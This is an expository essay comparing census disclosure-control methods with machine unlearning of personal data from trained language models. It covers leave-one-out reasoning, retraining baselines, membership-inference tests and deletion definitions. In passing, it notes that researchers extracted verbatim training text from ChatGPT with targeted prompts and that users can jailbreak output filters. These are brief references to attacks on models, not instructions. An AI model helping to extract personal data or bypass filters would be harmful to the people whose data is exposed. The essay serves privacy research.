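# Census disclosure control as a standard for removing personal data from trained models

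## What statistical agencies and unlearning methods each promise

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods and rules that statistics agencies use to keep published data from revealing facts about individual people and businesses. Some agencies call it disclosure limitation, and the US Census Bureau calls it disclosure avoidance. Machine unlearning is a younger field that looks for ways to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. An agency promises people who fill in a census form that nobody will learn their answers from the published results. A developer who reports having "unlearned" someone's personal data promises that the model no longer contains it. Agencies have worked on their promise since the 1970s, have attacked their own protections to test them, and have replaced those protections more than once. How far unlearning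 claims should have to meet the same standard depends first on what each side promises.

### What an agency publishes, and under what law

Statistical agencies release data mainly as tables and microdata. Tables count people who share characteristics, such as women aged 30 to 34 on one city block. Microdata has one record per person, without names or other direct identifiers. In *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, Abowd and Hawes (2022), both at the Census Bureau, put the output of the 2010 Census at about 150 billion statistics computed from about 1.5 billion confidential values, or roughly a hundred published numbers for each value collected. Many of these statistics describe a single census block, because states need block counts to draw voting districts. A block held 29 people on average in 2010.

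For decades, agencies protected microdata more strictly than tables. The 2010 microdata files fully identified only areas with at least 100,000 residents, while the tables included blocks with a single resident. Abowd and Hawes call the assumption that tables are safer to publish provably false, because anyone with enough detailed tables and computing power can reconstruct the individual records.

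Until the 1850 Census, US marshals posted each household's census entries in the town square. Congress passed the first confidentiality protections for census answers in 1879. Section 9 of the present law, Title 13 of the US Code, forbids officials to use the answers for anything except statistics, or to publish anything that would let a reader identify the data a particular person or business supplied (OpenJurist, *13 USC 9*). Staff swear an oath that binds them for life, and the maximum penalty for a breach is five years in federal prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Census Bureau's *Title 13, U.S. Code*.

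Section 9 gives no figure for how unlikely identification has to be. Guidance from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, an interagency body, describes the aim as a risk that is "very small". *The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018), a review for the British government's statistical service, explains that agencies do not aim for zero risk because they could reach it only by withholding everything. An agency therefore has to keep risk below a maximum set by law or good practice while keeping its data useful enough for its users to accept. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer also caution that disclosure control protects confidentiality, which concerns data, and only indirectly protects privacy, which concerns people.

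### Identity, attribute and inferential disclosure

Statisticians usually divide disclosures into three kinds, which the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *what types of disclosures can take place and be managed* briefly defines. One kind, identity disclosure, occurs when someone can match a known person to a released record. Deleting names does not prevent it, because microdata still contains quasi-identifiers such as address, sex and age. Each of these identifies hardly anyone alone, but together they can link an unnamed record to a named person in another file. An agency cannot simply drop them, because they are often the fields researchers most need.

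Attribute disclosure occurs when a release, even one without individual records, lets someone learn a new fact about a person. Suppose a table of benefit payments shows that a county has two recipients, who each receive between $40 and $59 a month. Anyone who knows that a neighbour in that county receives the benefit then knows the amount to within $20.

Inferential disclosure occurs when a release lets someone estimate a fact about a person more accurately than they otherwise could. If income closely tracks house prices in the published data, a reader can look up what the neighbours paid for their house and estimate what they earn. Agencies mostly tolerate this, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data states that disclosure control is not meant to prevent it. They tolerate it partly because people collect statistics in order to draw inferences, so an agency that tried to prevent inference would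 have almost nothing left to publish. Agencies also argue that patterns across a group predict individual members rather poorly.

Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer reject the boundary between attribute and inferential disclosure. They argue that every conclusion drawn from the data carries some error, so an apparently certain one differs from a probable one only in degree. They have a point, since even the benefit table misleads if a clerk miscoded one of the two payments. But their objection doesn't remove another difference between the benefit table and the house-price example, where the guess about the neighbours is much the same whether or not the neighbours' own answers are in the data.

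Agencies' methods against these risks have changed several times. Before 1990 the Census Bureau relied on suppression, or withholding values. In 1970, for example, it withheld tables that described fewer than five households. Data users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau concluded that suppression did not fully protect people. From 1990 to 2010 it relied on swapping, which exchanges the locations of similar households before the tables are made. After its own staff showed that they could rebuild individual records from the 2010 tables, it moved to differential privacy for 2020. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the probability of any output, and the Bureau met that limit by adding random noise to the counts. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise in any statistical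 product. It prefers coarsening (less detail, through rounding, grouping or ranges) and allows suppression as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), and applies only to new products. The order did not change the confidentiality sections of Title 13, so the Bureau must meet the same legal duty with fewer methods.

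### How a generative model retains personal data

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, much of it scraped from the web. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, and does not store the documents as separate records. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that nobody can locate one training example among the parameters and delete it like a row in a database. Personal data from the documents can still remain in the trained model.

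The plainest case is memorised text. If a training document contains the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", the trained model may reproduce it word for word. In *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of a Future of Privacy Forum expert meeting, Gray and Smith (2025) cite work in which Google DeepMind researchers used targeted prompts to extract verbatim training text from a 2023 version of ChatGPT.

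A model can also link a name to a fact without repeating any particular sentence. If someone's address appears on many web pages in different formats, a model trained on them may give it in wording that none of the pages used, and a check for copied strings would miss this. The experts whose views Gray and Smith report therefore wanted the test to match the method's purpose. If a method is supposed to unlearn facts about a person, the test should check whether the model still gives those facts in any wording.

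A model can also reveal information that no document contains. Bogen and colleagues imagine one text that says Carlos will attend a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another that says Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model trained on both can state that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. They call this latent information, as opposed to observed information, which appears in the training data. More troublingly, a model trained on the records of many people who resemble a certain patient may output a good guess at the patient's medical condition when prompted with their address and demographic details, even if its developer has removed every document about the patient. Such inferences can also be wrong, since Carlos may join the party by video, and a false statement about someone's health can still do harm.

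These forms of retention correspond fairly well to the statisticians' kinds of disclosure. A memorised line that includes a name discloses identity and attribute together, with no need to link quasi-identifiers. The guess about the patient is inferential disclosure, which agencies mostly leave alone. Privacy law is sometimes stricter. Bogen and colleagues report that California's regulators treat an inferred fact as personal information once a business uses it to build a profile of someone. An unlearning claim may therefore have to meet a requirement that disclosure control was never designed to satisfy.

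### The right to erasure and the unlearning it prompted

Since 2018, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has given people a right to erasure, better known as the right to be forgotten. They can demand that a company delete their personal data, subject to exceptions such as the public interest. Many machine learning researchers read the article as also covering models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still in dispute. If it is right, companies face an awkward choice. Destroying a model because one person objects would throw away what it learned from everybody else, and training a new one for each objection would cost too much.

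Unlearning research looks for something cheaper than either. The idea is older than the regulation. In 2001, Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio showed how to make one kind of classifier "decrement" a training example. Bogen and colleagues found 810 preprints on the subject up to early December 2024, of which only 20 predated 2016 and 428 appeared in 2024. At least 106 of the abstracts mention the GDPR or the right to be forgotten, a minority that fits their account of a field that began with deletion requests and then spread to copyright and safety.

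Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, set out the standard definitions. Call the training procedure $A$ and the training data $D$. The developer splits $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, which holds the data to be removed, and a retain set $D_r$, which holds everything else. Three models then matter:

- the original model, $A(D)$, trained on all the data;
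- the retrained model, $A(D_r)$, trained again from the same starting point on the retain set alone;
- the unlearned model, $U(A(D), D_r, D_f)$, which an unlearning method $U$ makes by altering the original.

Exact retraining means training the model again without $D_f$. Because $D_f$ has no influence on the retrained model, researchers use it as the reference for methods that need less computation. Approximate unlearning is any change to the existing model that is meant to imitate the retrained model with less computation.

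Exact retraining often takes too much computation for large models, and Alkhatib and colleagues point out that some owners no longer hold their complete training data. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a modular way to reduce the computation, in which the developer trains separate components on separate portions of the data and later retrains only those that used the forgotten portion. This keeps the guarantee of exact retraining, but the developer has to choose the design before training, so it cannot help with an existing model. Approximate methods can work on existing models, and certified versions come with a mathematical proof of closeness to retraining, though nearly all of these proofs are for models simpler than generative ones. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning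 methods as poorly understood.

Developers had put little exact or approximate unlearning into use by mid-2025. The experts at the Future of Privacy Forum's meeting agreed that both were still mainly research topics and that most companies relied on filters. A company that announces it has unlearned someone's data may therefore mean any of several quite different operations.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

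Bogen and colleagues separate two goals that both go under the name of unlearning. Removal aims to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. Output suppression aims to keep certain content out of what the system produces, either through further training that steers the model away from it or through a filter that blocks it before the user sees it. Readers who come from official statistics may misread the word "suppression", because an agency that suppresses a table cell does not release the number, while a developer's filter leaves the information in the model and tries to block every prompt that might draw it out.

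Either goal can be met without the other. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so for those images it is as good as a model exactly retrained without them. The prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable likeness, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World. The forget set could be widened to include such photographs, but Bogen and colleagues doubt that there is a natural place to stop, since the next candidates are people in costume and then other cartoon mice. Similarly, a model retrained without a particular phone number has still learned from other phone numbers and may generate that one.

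A 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union is the opposite case. It required Google to act on people's requests to remove links from the results for searches on their names, in the versions of its search engine for EU member states, but not to delete the information from its underlying storage. Filters on a generative model similarly change the outputs and leave the stored data in place. Sometimes the operator has to keep the item being blocked, because a filter that blocks a phone number needs some way to recognise it.

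Researchers disagree about which goal should count as unlearning. Alkhatib and colleagues favor limiting outputs. They would choose a model that trained on someone's data but has a certified limit on revealing it over one that never trained on the data but might still reveal the facts. But an output filter does nothing for a person who objects to a company using their data without consent. One of the experts in Gray and Smith's summary also observed that users can jailbreak filters by using crafted prompts to get around them, and concluded that what a model stores matters regardless of what it normally outputs. Developers who publish a model's parameters for anyone to download have even less control, because the download does not include the filter.

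Statistical agencies mainly address complaints about the disclosure of personal data, while unlearning methods address complaints about its use. Section 9 of Title 13 also separates the two, with one clause limiting how officials may use census answers and another limiting what they may publish. Disclosure control grew out of the publication clause. The Census Bureau keeps every record and promises only that nobody will learn a person's answers from its releases. Its methods are therefore most relevant to claims about a model's outputs, and help little in deciding whether someone's data should have been in the training set.

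### A list of records and a model that takes any prompt

Even for claims about outputs, the two settings differ in ways that determine which census methods can carry over. An agency starts from a fixed list in which each person has one record with the same few fields, so staff can work out before publication who stands out in which block. A developer starts from scraped data that nobody has organised by person. Information about Susan may be spread over other people's posts, with her name spelled several ways and her address written differently each time, and she may appear in the background of a stranger's photograph. Searching for these traces with software is expensive at this scale and produces errors. A forget set for one person is therefore an estimate of where that person's data lies, whereas removing someone from a census file means deleting one record.

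The agency also chooses every number it releases. Even 150 billion statistics are a finite list that staff can examine, or attack, before publication. A generative model responds to any prompt, and no one can list its possible outputs in advance, so a developer has to test a sample of prompts and generalize from the results. Users can also reintroduce forgotten material in a prompt, after which the model behaves as if it had never lost it. Bogen and colleagues cite work by Ilia Shumailov and others on this problem, called "ununlearning". Online databases that let users request their own tabulations are a partial precedent in official statistics. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer describe how a sequence of permitted queries, known as a tracker, can isolate the values of one person's record even when the database refuses queries about groups that small.

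A statistical agency protects its data before release because it cannot call back a published table, whereas unlearning usually starts after release, when someone discovers that a model contains their data and objects. By then other people may already have extracted the data by prompting the model or, if the developer published the parameters, may hold copies that the developer cannot correct.

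## Comparing a release with one made without the person's data

Census Bureau researchers define a disclosure by comparing the tables the Bureau released with hypothetical tables prepared in the same way from a file that lacks one person's record. If the real tables let an attacker infer something about that person that the hypothetical ones would not, the Bureau has disclosed the person's answers. An inference that both sets of tables support equally well, such as a guess at a neighbour's income from local house prices, is not a disclosure, even when it is correct and unwelcome.

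Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, call this comparison leave-one-out reasoning. The term comes from robust statistics, where an analyst drops one observation to see how much a result changes. One of their examples is Lincoln County, West Virginia, where the 2020 Census counted 20,463 people, 96.7% of whom identified as White alone. Anyone who knows that Jane Doe lives there can infer with 96.7% confidence that she is White. They could infer this even if she had never returned the form, so the inference doesn't break the Bureau's promise to keep her data confidential.

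Another example is a study that followed volunteers from 1959 to 1972 and established that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers born after 1972 pay more for insurance because of that finding, but the study cannot have disclosed their data, because it had none. Abowd and colleagues concede that this reasoning conflicts with the common view that any harmful inference from a publication breaches confidentiality. They regard such inferences as a policy matter, outside the scope of disclosure control.

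### A worked example

Abowd and colleagues describe a census block with 20 male residents. Twelve are non-Hispanic White, five are non-Hispanic Black, one is non-Hispanic Asian, one is Hispanic Black and one is Hispanic White. The Hispanic White man is 21 and the others are 20. An attacker already knows everyone's name, sex and age, and wants to learn their race and ethnicity.

The attacker could guess the block's most common value for everybody, or guess at random in proportion to the block's counts. The attacker could also reconstruct 20 unnamed records from the published tables and match them to the names by sex and age. The table gives each method's chance of being right about two of the residents, with and without the man's record in the data.

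| Resident | Method | Record included | Record left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A non-Hispanic White man, 20 | Most common value | 100% | 100% |
| | Proportional guess | 60% | 58% |
| | Matching by age | 63% | 61% |
| The Hispanic White man, 21 | Most common value | 0% | 0% |
| | Proportional guess | 5% | 0% |
| | Matching by age | 100% | 0% |

The attacker can be certain to guess the White 20-year-old's race correctly, but this is not disclosure, because the guess would be the same without his record. Matching the 21-year-old succeeds every time if he answered the census and never if he did not, so the tables have disclosed his answers. Counting the attacker's correct inferences would make the two men look equally exposed.

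Running the comparison for the whole country would mean deleting one resident from the confidential file, redoing the swapping, tabulation and attack, and then repeating the process for every other resident. Abowd and colleagues call this computationally intractable, so they use the two kinds of guess as a baseline and compare the guesses' precision with the attack's. Precision is the share of putative reidentifications, the matches an attacker believes, that are correct when checked against the true records.

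Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. With the target's record left out, guessing the most common value is right for every White resident and wrong for the Asian resident, so it is 90% accurate. Guessing in proportion to the other residents' races is right 8/9 of the time for each White resident and never for the Asian resident, which averages 80%. Abowd and colleagues give 81.1%, apparently by allowing a 1/9 chance for the Asian resident as well. To save computation, they leave the target's record in and use upper limits. For the most common value, the limit is its share of the block, 90%. For the proportional guess, it is the sum of the squared shares, $\sum_i p_i^2$, which here is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%. These limits slightly favour guessing, so the gap between them and the attack's accuracy probably understates how much the tables leaked.

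The comparison is clearest for people who are unique in their block by sex and age and who also differ from the block's most common race and ethnicity. Without their records, the attacker would have had nothing to match. In 2010, 44% of people were unique by block, sex and age or age group. For those who also differed from the most common race and ethnicity, guessing the most common one is always wrong, but the attack was right about 95% of the time for the 3.4 million of them in blocks it reconstructed perfectly. Abowd and colleagues treat the failure of a protection as a matter of degree and don't say how large a gap amounts to a breach, so an agency or developer who adopts their definition still has to choose a threshold.

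### Retraining as the same comparison

For a trained model, the imaginary release is the retrained model $A(D_r)$, made by the same procedure without the forget set $D_f$. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models, and the comparison has to be between probability distributions. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as the unlearned model $U(A(D), D_r, D_f)$ having the same distribution as $A(D_r)$. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to be at most a distance $\tau$ apart, which can be measured on the models' parameters or on their outputs.

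Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that meet this definition, and to use other names for filters, edited facts and models trained to refuse certain questions. One reason is that a retrained model may still answer some questions about the forgotten data correctly, just as a model that had never seen Jane Doe's data could still infer that she is probably White. A model that refuses everything would therefore score higher than the retrained model on a test that rewards wrong answers.

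Some widely used unlearning tests do not always compare the model with one retrained without the data to be removed. TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors, makes this comparison, but Yoon and colleagues found later papers that used TOFU and left it out. MUSE makes the comparison when it tests for membership, but scores memorised text by how little of it the model reproduces. RWKU, which tests the removal of real-world knowledge, has no retrained reference.

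The main obstacle to this comparison is the computing it requires. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a model's predictions change when its training set gains or loses a record. The retraining method required training 4,500 small networks, which took 100 hours of computing on graphics processors. A mathematical approximation gave closely correlated results in 40 minutes, but for networks far simpler than a language model. Outside researchers also usually lack the training data. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) notes that benchmarks such as TOFU therefore use a substitute reference model, trained only on the benchmark's own small retain set.

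A developer who plans ahead can make a fairer comparison. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch, both with and without a set of inserted texts that included biographies. They randomly chose how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256, so comparing otherwise similar texts shows the effect of including one. They found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set, so a password that occurs once is easier to extract from a model trained on less data. Their largest training set had 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, so their figures may not hold for commercial models.

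Even when a retrained model is available for comparison, how close an unlearned model is to it depends on what is measured. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) compared 234 unlearned models that handle images and text with models trained only on the retain set. Of the unlearned models that still worked well, 78% had moved closer to the retrained model in their accuracy scores, but 94% had moved farther from it in their activations, the internal numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. A developer who reported only accuracy scores could therefore truthfully claim that unlearning had brought a model closer to the retrained one, even though its activations had moved farther away.

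### Testing the test: Gulati and Wunder

A retrained model can also show whether a test of unlearning works. Gulati and Wunder (2026) used retrained models this way in *Deletion You Can Check*, in experiments small enough to make retraining practical. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, by training them further on data from two benchmarks, ArxivMIA, which contains abstracts of research papers, and BookMIA, which contains text from books.

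In each run, Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records, 200 of which formed the forget set. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on only the other 800 records to get the exactly retrained model. This second model shows what deletion from the fine-tuning data should look like. It does not show what deletion from the original training set should look like, and they did not control that data.

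They tested both kinds of model with membership inference. Their score is how badly a model predicts a record's text, divided by how badly the original model predicted it. They then computed the AUC, which is how often a forgotten record scores higher than a comparison record that was never in the fine-tuning data. An AUC of 0.5 means the score cannot separate the two groups, and an AUC near 0 or 1 means it separates them well. An exactly retrained model has seen neither group during fine-tuning, so its AUC should be about 0.5.

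On ArxivMIA it was 0.474 for Llama and 0.473 for Qwen, which is close enough. On BookMIA it was 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen. The usual interpretation of these figures would be that retraining had failed to remove records the retrained models had never been fine-tuned on.

Gulati and Wunder traced the problem to the comparison group. BookMIA sorts its books by whether they were probably in a model's original training data. The forgotten records came from the probable members and the comparison records from the probable non-members, so the score partly reflected differences between the two sets of books. When Gulati and Wunder compared the forgotten records with 300 unused records from the same pool, Qwen's score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this correction only after seeing the failure and did not try it on Llama, so it supports their explanation in only one of the two cases.

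The Bureau's baselines depend on a similar choice. Guesses based on a different block's residents could make an attack on the 20 men look far more revealing, or less, than it was. A quick check before fine-tuning would not have exposed the problem with BookMIA, because the same score was then about 0.46 on both benchmarks.

Gulati and Wunder then judged three approximate methods. A method had to meet four criteria at once, in the same model:

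- **Membership removal.** The AUC must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. This criterion applies only where exact retraining also falls in that range.
- **Targeted shift.** The model must get worse at predicting the forget set, roughly as a retrained model does, without changing much on the retain set. If $L$ is the average prediction error, or loss, the shift on a set of records $P$ is
$$\mathrm{TSF}(P) = \frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}(P) - L_{\text{fine-tuned}}(P)}{L_{\text{retrained}}(D_f) - L_{\text{fine-tuned}}(D_f)}.$$
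Exact retraining scores 1 on the forget set by definition. A method must reach at least 0.5 there and stay between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retain set.
- **Utility.** Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, may rise by at most 10% on the retain set and on separate test text.
- **A valid run.** The run must finish without undefined or infinite losses, and without a loss above 20 on any batch of training data.

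The paper describes these thresholds, which were fixed before its main runs, as engineering tolerances. It also reports how much a model shifts without any deletion. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random choices gave a shift of about zero. Fine-tuning on 200 new records gave a shift of 0.132 on ArxivMIA, so routine maintenance can look like a small amount of forgetting.

Exact retraining met every criterion in all three runs with Llama on ArxivMIA, the only combination that allowed a proper test of the approximate methods. None of those methods passed in any setting tested. One method, gradient ascent with retain descent, raises a model's error on the forget set while continuing to train it on the retain set. In four of its stronger settings, the average AUC fell within the accepted range because the models had lost most of their ability to predict text. Perplexity on retained text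 rose at least 12-fold, and about 49 million-fold in the worst case. In a milder setting, the three-run averages met the shift and utility thresholds, but only one of the three models met both, and none met the membership criterion.

The result covers only particular settings of three methods on one small model and one set of abstracts, and other settings or larger models might pass. A stronger attack might also succeed even when the AUC is near 0.5. The procedure is more widely useful than this result. A developer who wants to rely on a membership test should first run it on a model known not to have trained on the data, with a comparison group that matches the deleted records.

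### Deletion as control

Retraining addresses personal data in a dataset, but services that other people use also contain personal data. In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023) look for a definition of deletion that covers cloud storage, public bulletin boards and telephone directories as well as trained models. An earlier definition, which they call deletion-as-confidentiality, requires that after Alice deletes her data, nobody can tell whether she ever used the service. Private storage can meet this requirement, but a bulletin board cannot, because other people have read her posts.

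Their alternative, deletion-as-control, lets a service use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. Afterwards its internal state must not depend on her data, except through the effects her data has already had on other people. If Bob reposted Alice's posts under his own name, the service may keep his copies.

To make this exact, Cohen and colleagues imagine recording every message that other people sent to the service and replaying those messages to a copy of it that has never dealt with Alice. Services may make random choices, so the replay may use different ones. The definition is met if some procedure can pick random choices for the replay that satisfy two conditions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the replay must end in the same state as the real service. The replay's random choices must also look like ordinary ones, in the sense that for every event $E$

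$$\Pr[R' \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R \in E] + \delta,$$

and likewise with $R$ and $R'$ exchanged, where $R$ stands for the real random choices and $R'$ for those in the replay.

In one of their examples, a service starts from a random string of bits and, for each message, flips the bits where the message has a 1. Suppose it starts at 0110, Alice sends 0011 and everyone else's messages combine to 1000. The final state is 1101. If the service had started at 0101 and Alice had sent nothing, it would also have ended at 1101. Both starting strings are equally likely, so the final state is just as likely to have arisen without her message, and the service can honour her deletion request by doing nothing.

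The same reasoning applies to a model trained with differential privacy. Since one person's data has almost no influence on such a model, the developer can delete the dataset after training, ignore later requests and still satisfy the definition. Anvith Thudi and others object that a definition is not well defined if a developer can do nothing and claim to have unlearned. Cohen and colleagues reply that there is nothing to undo if one person had almost no effect. That is persuasive for a single person, but the protection weakens in proportion to the size of the group that asks. If everyone in a dataset asked for deletion, exact retraining would leave an untrained model, while the differentially private model would work as well as before.

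Cohen and colleagues accept that this is the wrong answer when a company collected the data without proper consent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case with the photo app Everalbum through algorithmic disgorgement, which requires a company to give up what it gained from such data. A developer should not be able to escape such an order by pointing to differential privacy.

### One document or one person

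Any comparison with a model trained without Alice's data requires deciding which data is hers, and Bob's copies make that difficult. The Bureau can identify each person's records fairly well. For the 2010 attack, Abowd and colleagues used its record-linkage system, which replaces names and addresses with internal keys. This left 276 million linkable records, 89% of the file. Most of the others were incomplete or contained answers that the Bureau had filled in by statistical methods. When a key appeared twice in a block, they kept one record at random. They did not remove repeats across blocks, so a person counted in two blocks could still have two records.

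Web text has no such keys, and leaving out one document may show little about how much a model reveals about the person in it. Suppose Alice's old address appears in 50 documents. A model retrained without one of them still learns the address from the other 49. Comparing the two models, the developer could correctly report that this document disclosed almost nothing, even though anyone could still get the address from the model.

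Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured this effect. They trained 400 small language models on random quarters of a dataset, and compared how well models predicted a document $x$ when they had trained on it and when they had not:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big].$$

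Here $S$ is a random part of the data and $M$ is the model's accuracy in predicting the document's words. Documents with many near-duplicates scored low. This suited Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to separate rare memorised details from common phrases. In a privacy test, however, a low score can hide a fact about someone that many pages repeat.

Protecting a person therefore means leaving out more than one document, but how much more is a choice. A developer could leave out everything Alice wrote, which fits the idea that people should control their own data. Leaving out everything that mentions her would also remove Bob's reposts, news reports and other people's recollections, which other people may have good reasons to keep. The choice also affects mathematical guarantees. If a guarantee limits the influence of any one document to ε, and 50 documents concern Alice, the limit for Alice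 is 50ε, which may not protect her.

### Finding the copies and paraphrases

Near-copies of a passage are hard to find, but they can also help a model memorise it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted artificial passages of 100 tokens into books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a language model on them. A membership test recognised a passage with an AUC of 0.90 when all ten copies were identical, and 0.87 when nine of them each had four tokens changed. The AUC for a single copy was only 0.59, so the altered copies had reinforced each other. Almost 30% of the repeated passages they found in the Pile, a widely used training set, also had a near-copy with at most four tokens changed.

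Removing exact duplicates before training only partly prevents memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that it cut the share of memorised passages from 3.6% to 1.2% among those repeated fewer than 35 times, but made no difference for passages repeated more than about 100 times. Paraphrases are harder to remove than exact duplicates because they may share no words with the original. *From Domains to Instances* distinguishes the real forget set, which contains passages from the training data, from an ideal one that also includes paraphrases of those passages and statements that follow logically from them.

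The person making the request cannot supply the list either. *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes two possible errors. A request may omit something the model has memorised, which then remains, or include something the model never saw, in which case unlearning damages the model for no benefit. Unlearning methods generally take the list as given, and *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) observes that they do not address which personal data a model has memorised.

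It is unclear how much an incomplete list matters. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) found that hiding up to about 30% of the forget data barely changed the results of two methods. The test used text about hazardous technical knowledge, where many passages cover the same material, so the result may not hold for a phone number, which neighbouring passages do not contain.

*PrivUn* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of personal data. It tested unlearning methods on emails from the Enron Corporation, giving them a list of only some of the private details they were supposed to remove. With one method, later fine-tuning recovered 53.10% of the listed details and 53.30% of the unlisted ones. Unlearning had evidently spread to the unlisted details, but who had emailed whom did not predict which details the model forgot (a correlation of −0.04). Similarity in how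 the details affected the model's parameters during training did predict this (0.73). A developer therefore can't assume that unlearning some of Alice's emails will also remove the rest of her correspondence from the model.

### Facts that other facts imply

A deleted fact can remain as latent information, which a model infers by combining other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter books in which a model no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but can still infer it from who their parents are. It proposes finding the facts that support the inference and removing a minimal set that blocks every known way to make it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) likewise criticises methods that delete a fact directly and ignore the facts connected to it.

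The effect of such connections varies with the removal method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that closely connected facts were harder to remove with a method that overwrites the model's answers with substitutes, but were forgotten most often with a method based on gradient ascent. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that findings about general knowledge should not be assumed to hold for addresses and social insurance numbers, which have few logical ties to other facts. Family relationships and employers do have such ties, as does an address shared by several relatives.

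Exact retraining leaves these inferences in place. If the forget set contains only the statement that two people are siblings, there is no disclosure under the leave-one-out standard, because the inference came from data about their parents that stayed in the training set. That is reasonable for Jane Doe, since the inference about her rests on what thousands of residents of her county have in common, but it is much harder to accept when the inference rests on two documents about someone's mother and father. To prevent that inference, the developer would have to include the parents' data in the forget set, and the parents may not have asked for that.

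## Measuring the risk to the most exposed people

In the block of 20 men, the tables disclosed one resident's answers and gave an attacker almost nothing new about the other 19. Averaging the risk over the block would make the release look nearly harmless, even though one man lost his confidentiality completely. Agencies have several measures for finding the few cells or records that stand out, but each overlooks some people. Researchers who test trained models at first measured average risk, and have been moving away from averages since about 2021.

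### Small cells and dominant firms

The simplest measure is a minimum cell count. The agency picks a threshold $t$ and treats a cell as sensitive if its count $n$ satisfies $0 < n < t$. Suppose $t$ is 5 and a town's table shows who receives a disability benefit:

| Age | Receive the benefit | Do not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 12 | 188 |
| 40–59 | 3 | 147 |
| 60 and over | 40 | 0 |

Only the count of 3 falls below the threshold, but the bottom row reveals more. It shows that every resident aged 60 or over receives the benefit, so anyone who knows that a neighbour is 65 can tell that the neighbour receives it. A minimum count protects people who differ from those around them, but not groups in which everyone has the same answer.

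Tables about businesses usually give totals, such as turnover, and a cell that covers plenty of firms can still expose one that is much larger than the rest. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer mention two rules for finding such cells, the dominance rule and the p% rule. Write the firms' figures in descending order as $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and their total as $X$. Under the dominance rule, a cell is sensitive if its largest $n$ firms account for more than $d$% of the total:

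$$x_1 + \dots + x_n > \frac{d}{100}X.$$

Under the p% rule, it is sensitive if the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's figure to within $p$%:

$$X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}x_1.$$

The second-largest firm can subtract its own figure from the total, which leaves only the largest firm's figure plus whatever the smaller firms contributed.

| Trade | Largest firm | Second-largest | All others | Total | Error in the estimate |
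|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | 80 | 12 | 8 | 100 | 10% |
| Garages | 50 | 49 | 1 | 100 | 2% |

The dominance rule with $n = 1$ and $d = 75$ flags only the bakeries as sensitive, although the second-largest garage can work out its rival's turnover almost exactly. The p% rule with $p = 15$ flags both trades. But it assumes an attacker who knows only one firm's figure, and two firms that pool their figures can estimate a rival's turnover more closely.

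A model has no table cells, so neither rule has a direct counterpart for models. The nearest equivalent would be a count of the people whose documents contributed to a given answer, and a developer cannot get that count from the parameters.

### Records that look alike

Agencies have traditionally protected a microdata file and then measured the remaining risk. Computer scientists introduced privacy models, conditions that cap the risk in advance. The oldest is k-anonymity, which requires at least $k$ records to share each combination of quasi-identifiers in the file. An attacker who knows someone's characteristics then has at most a $1/k$ chance of picking the right record. An agency can meet the condition by replacing exact ages with ranges or by blanking out unusual values.

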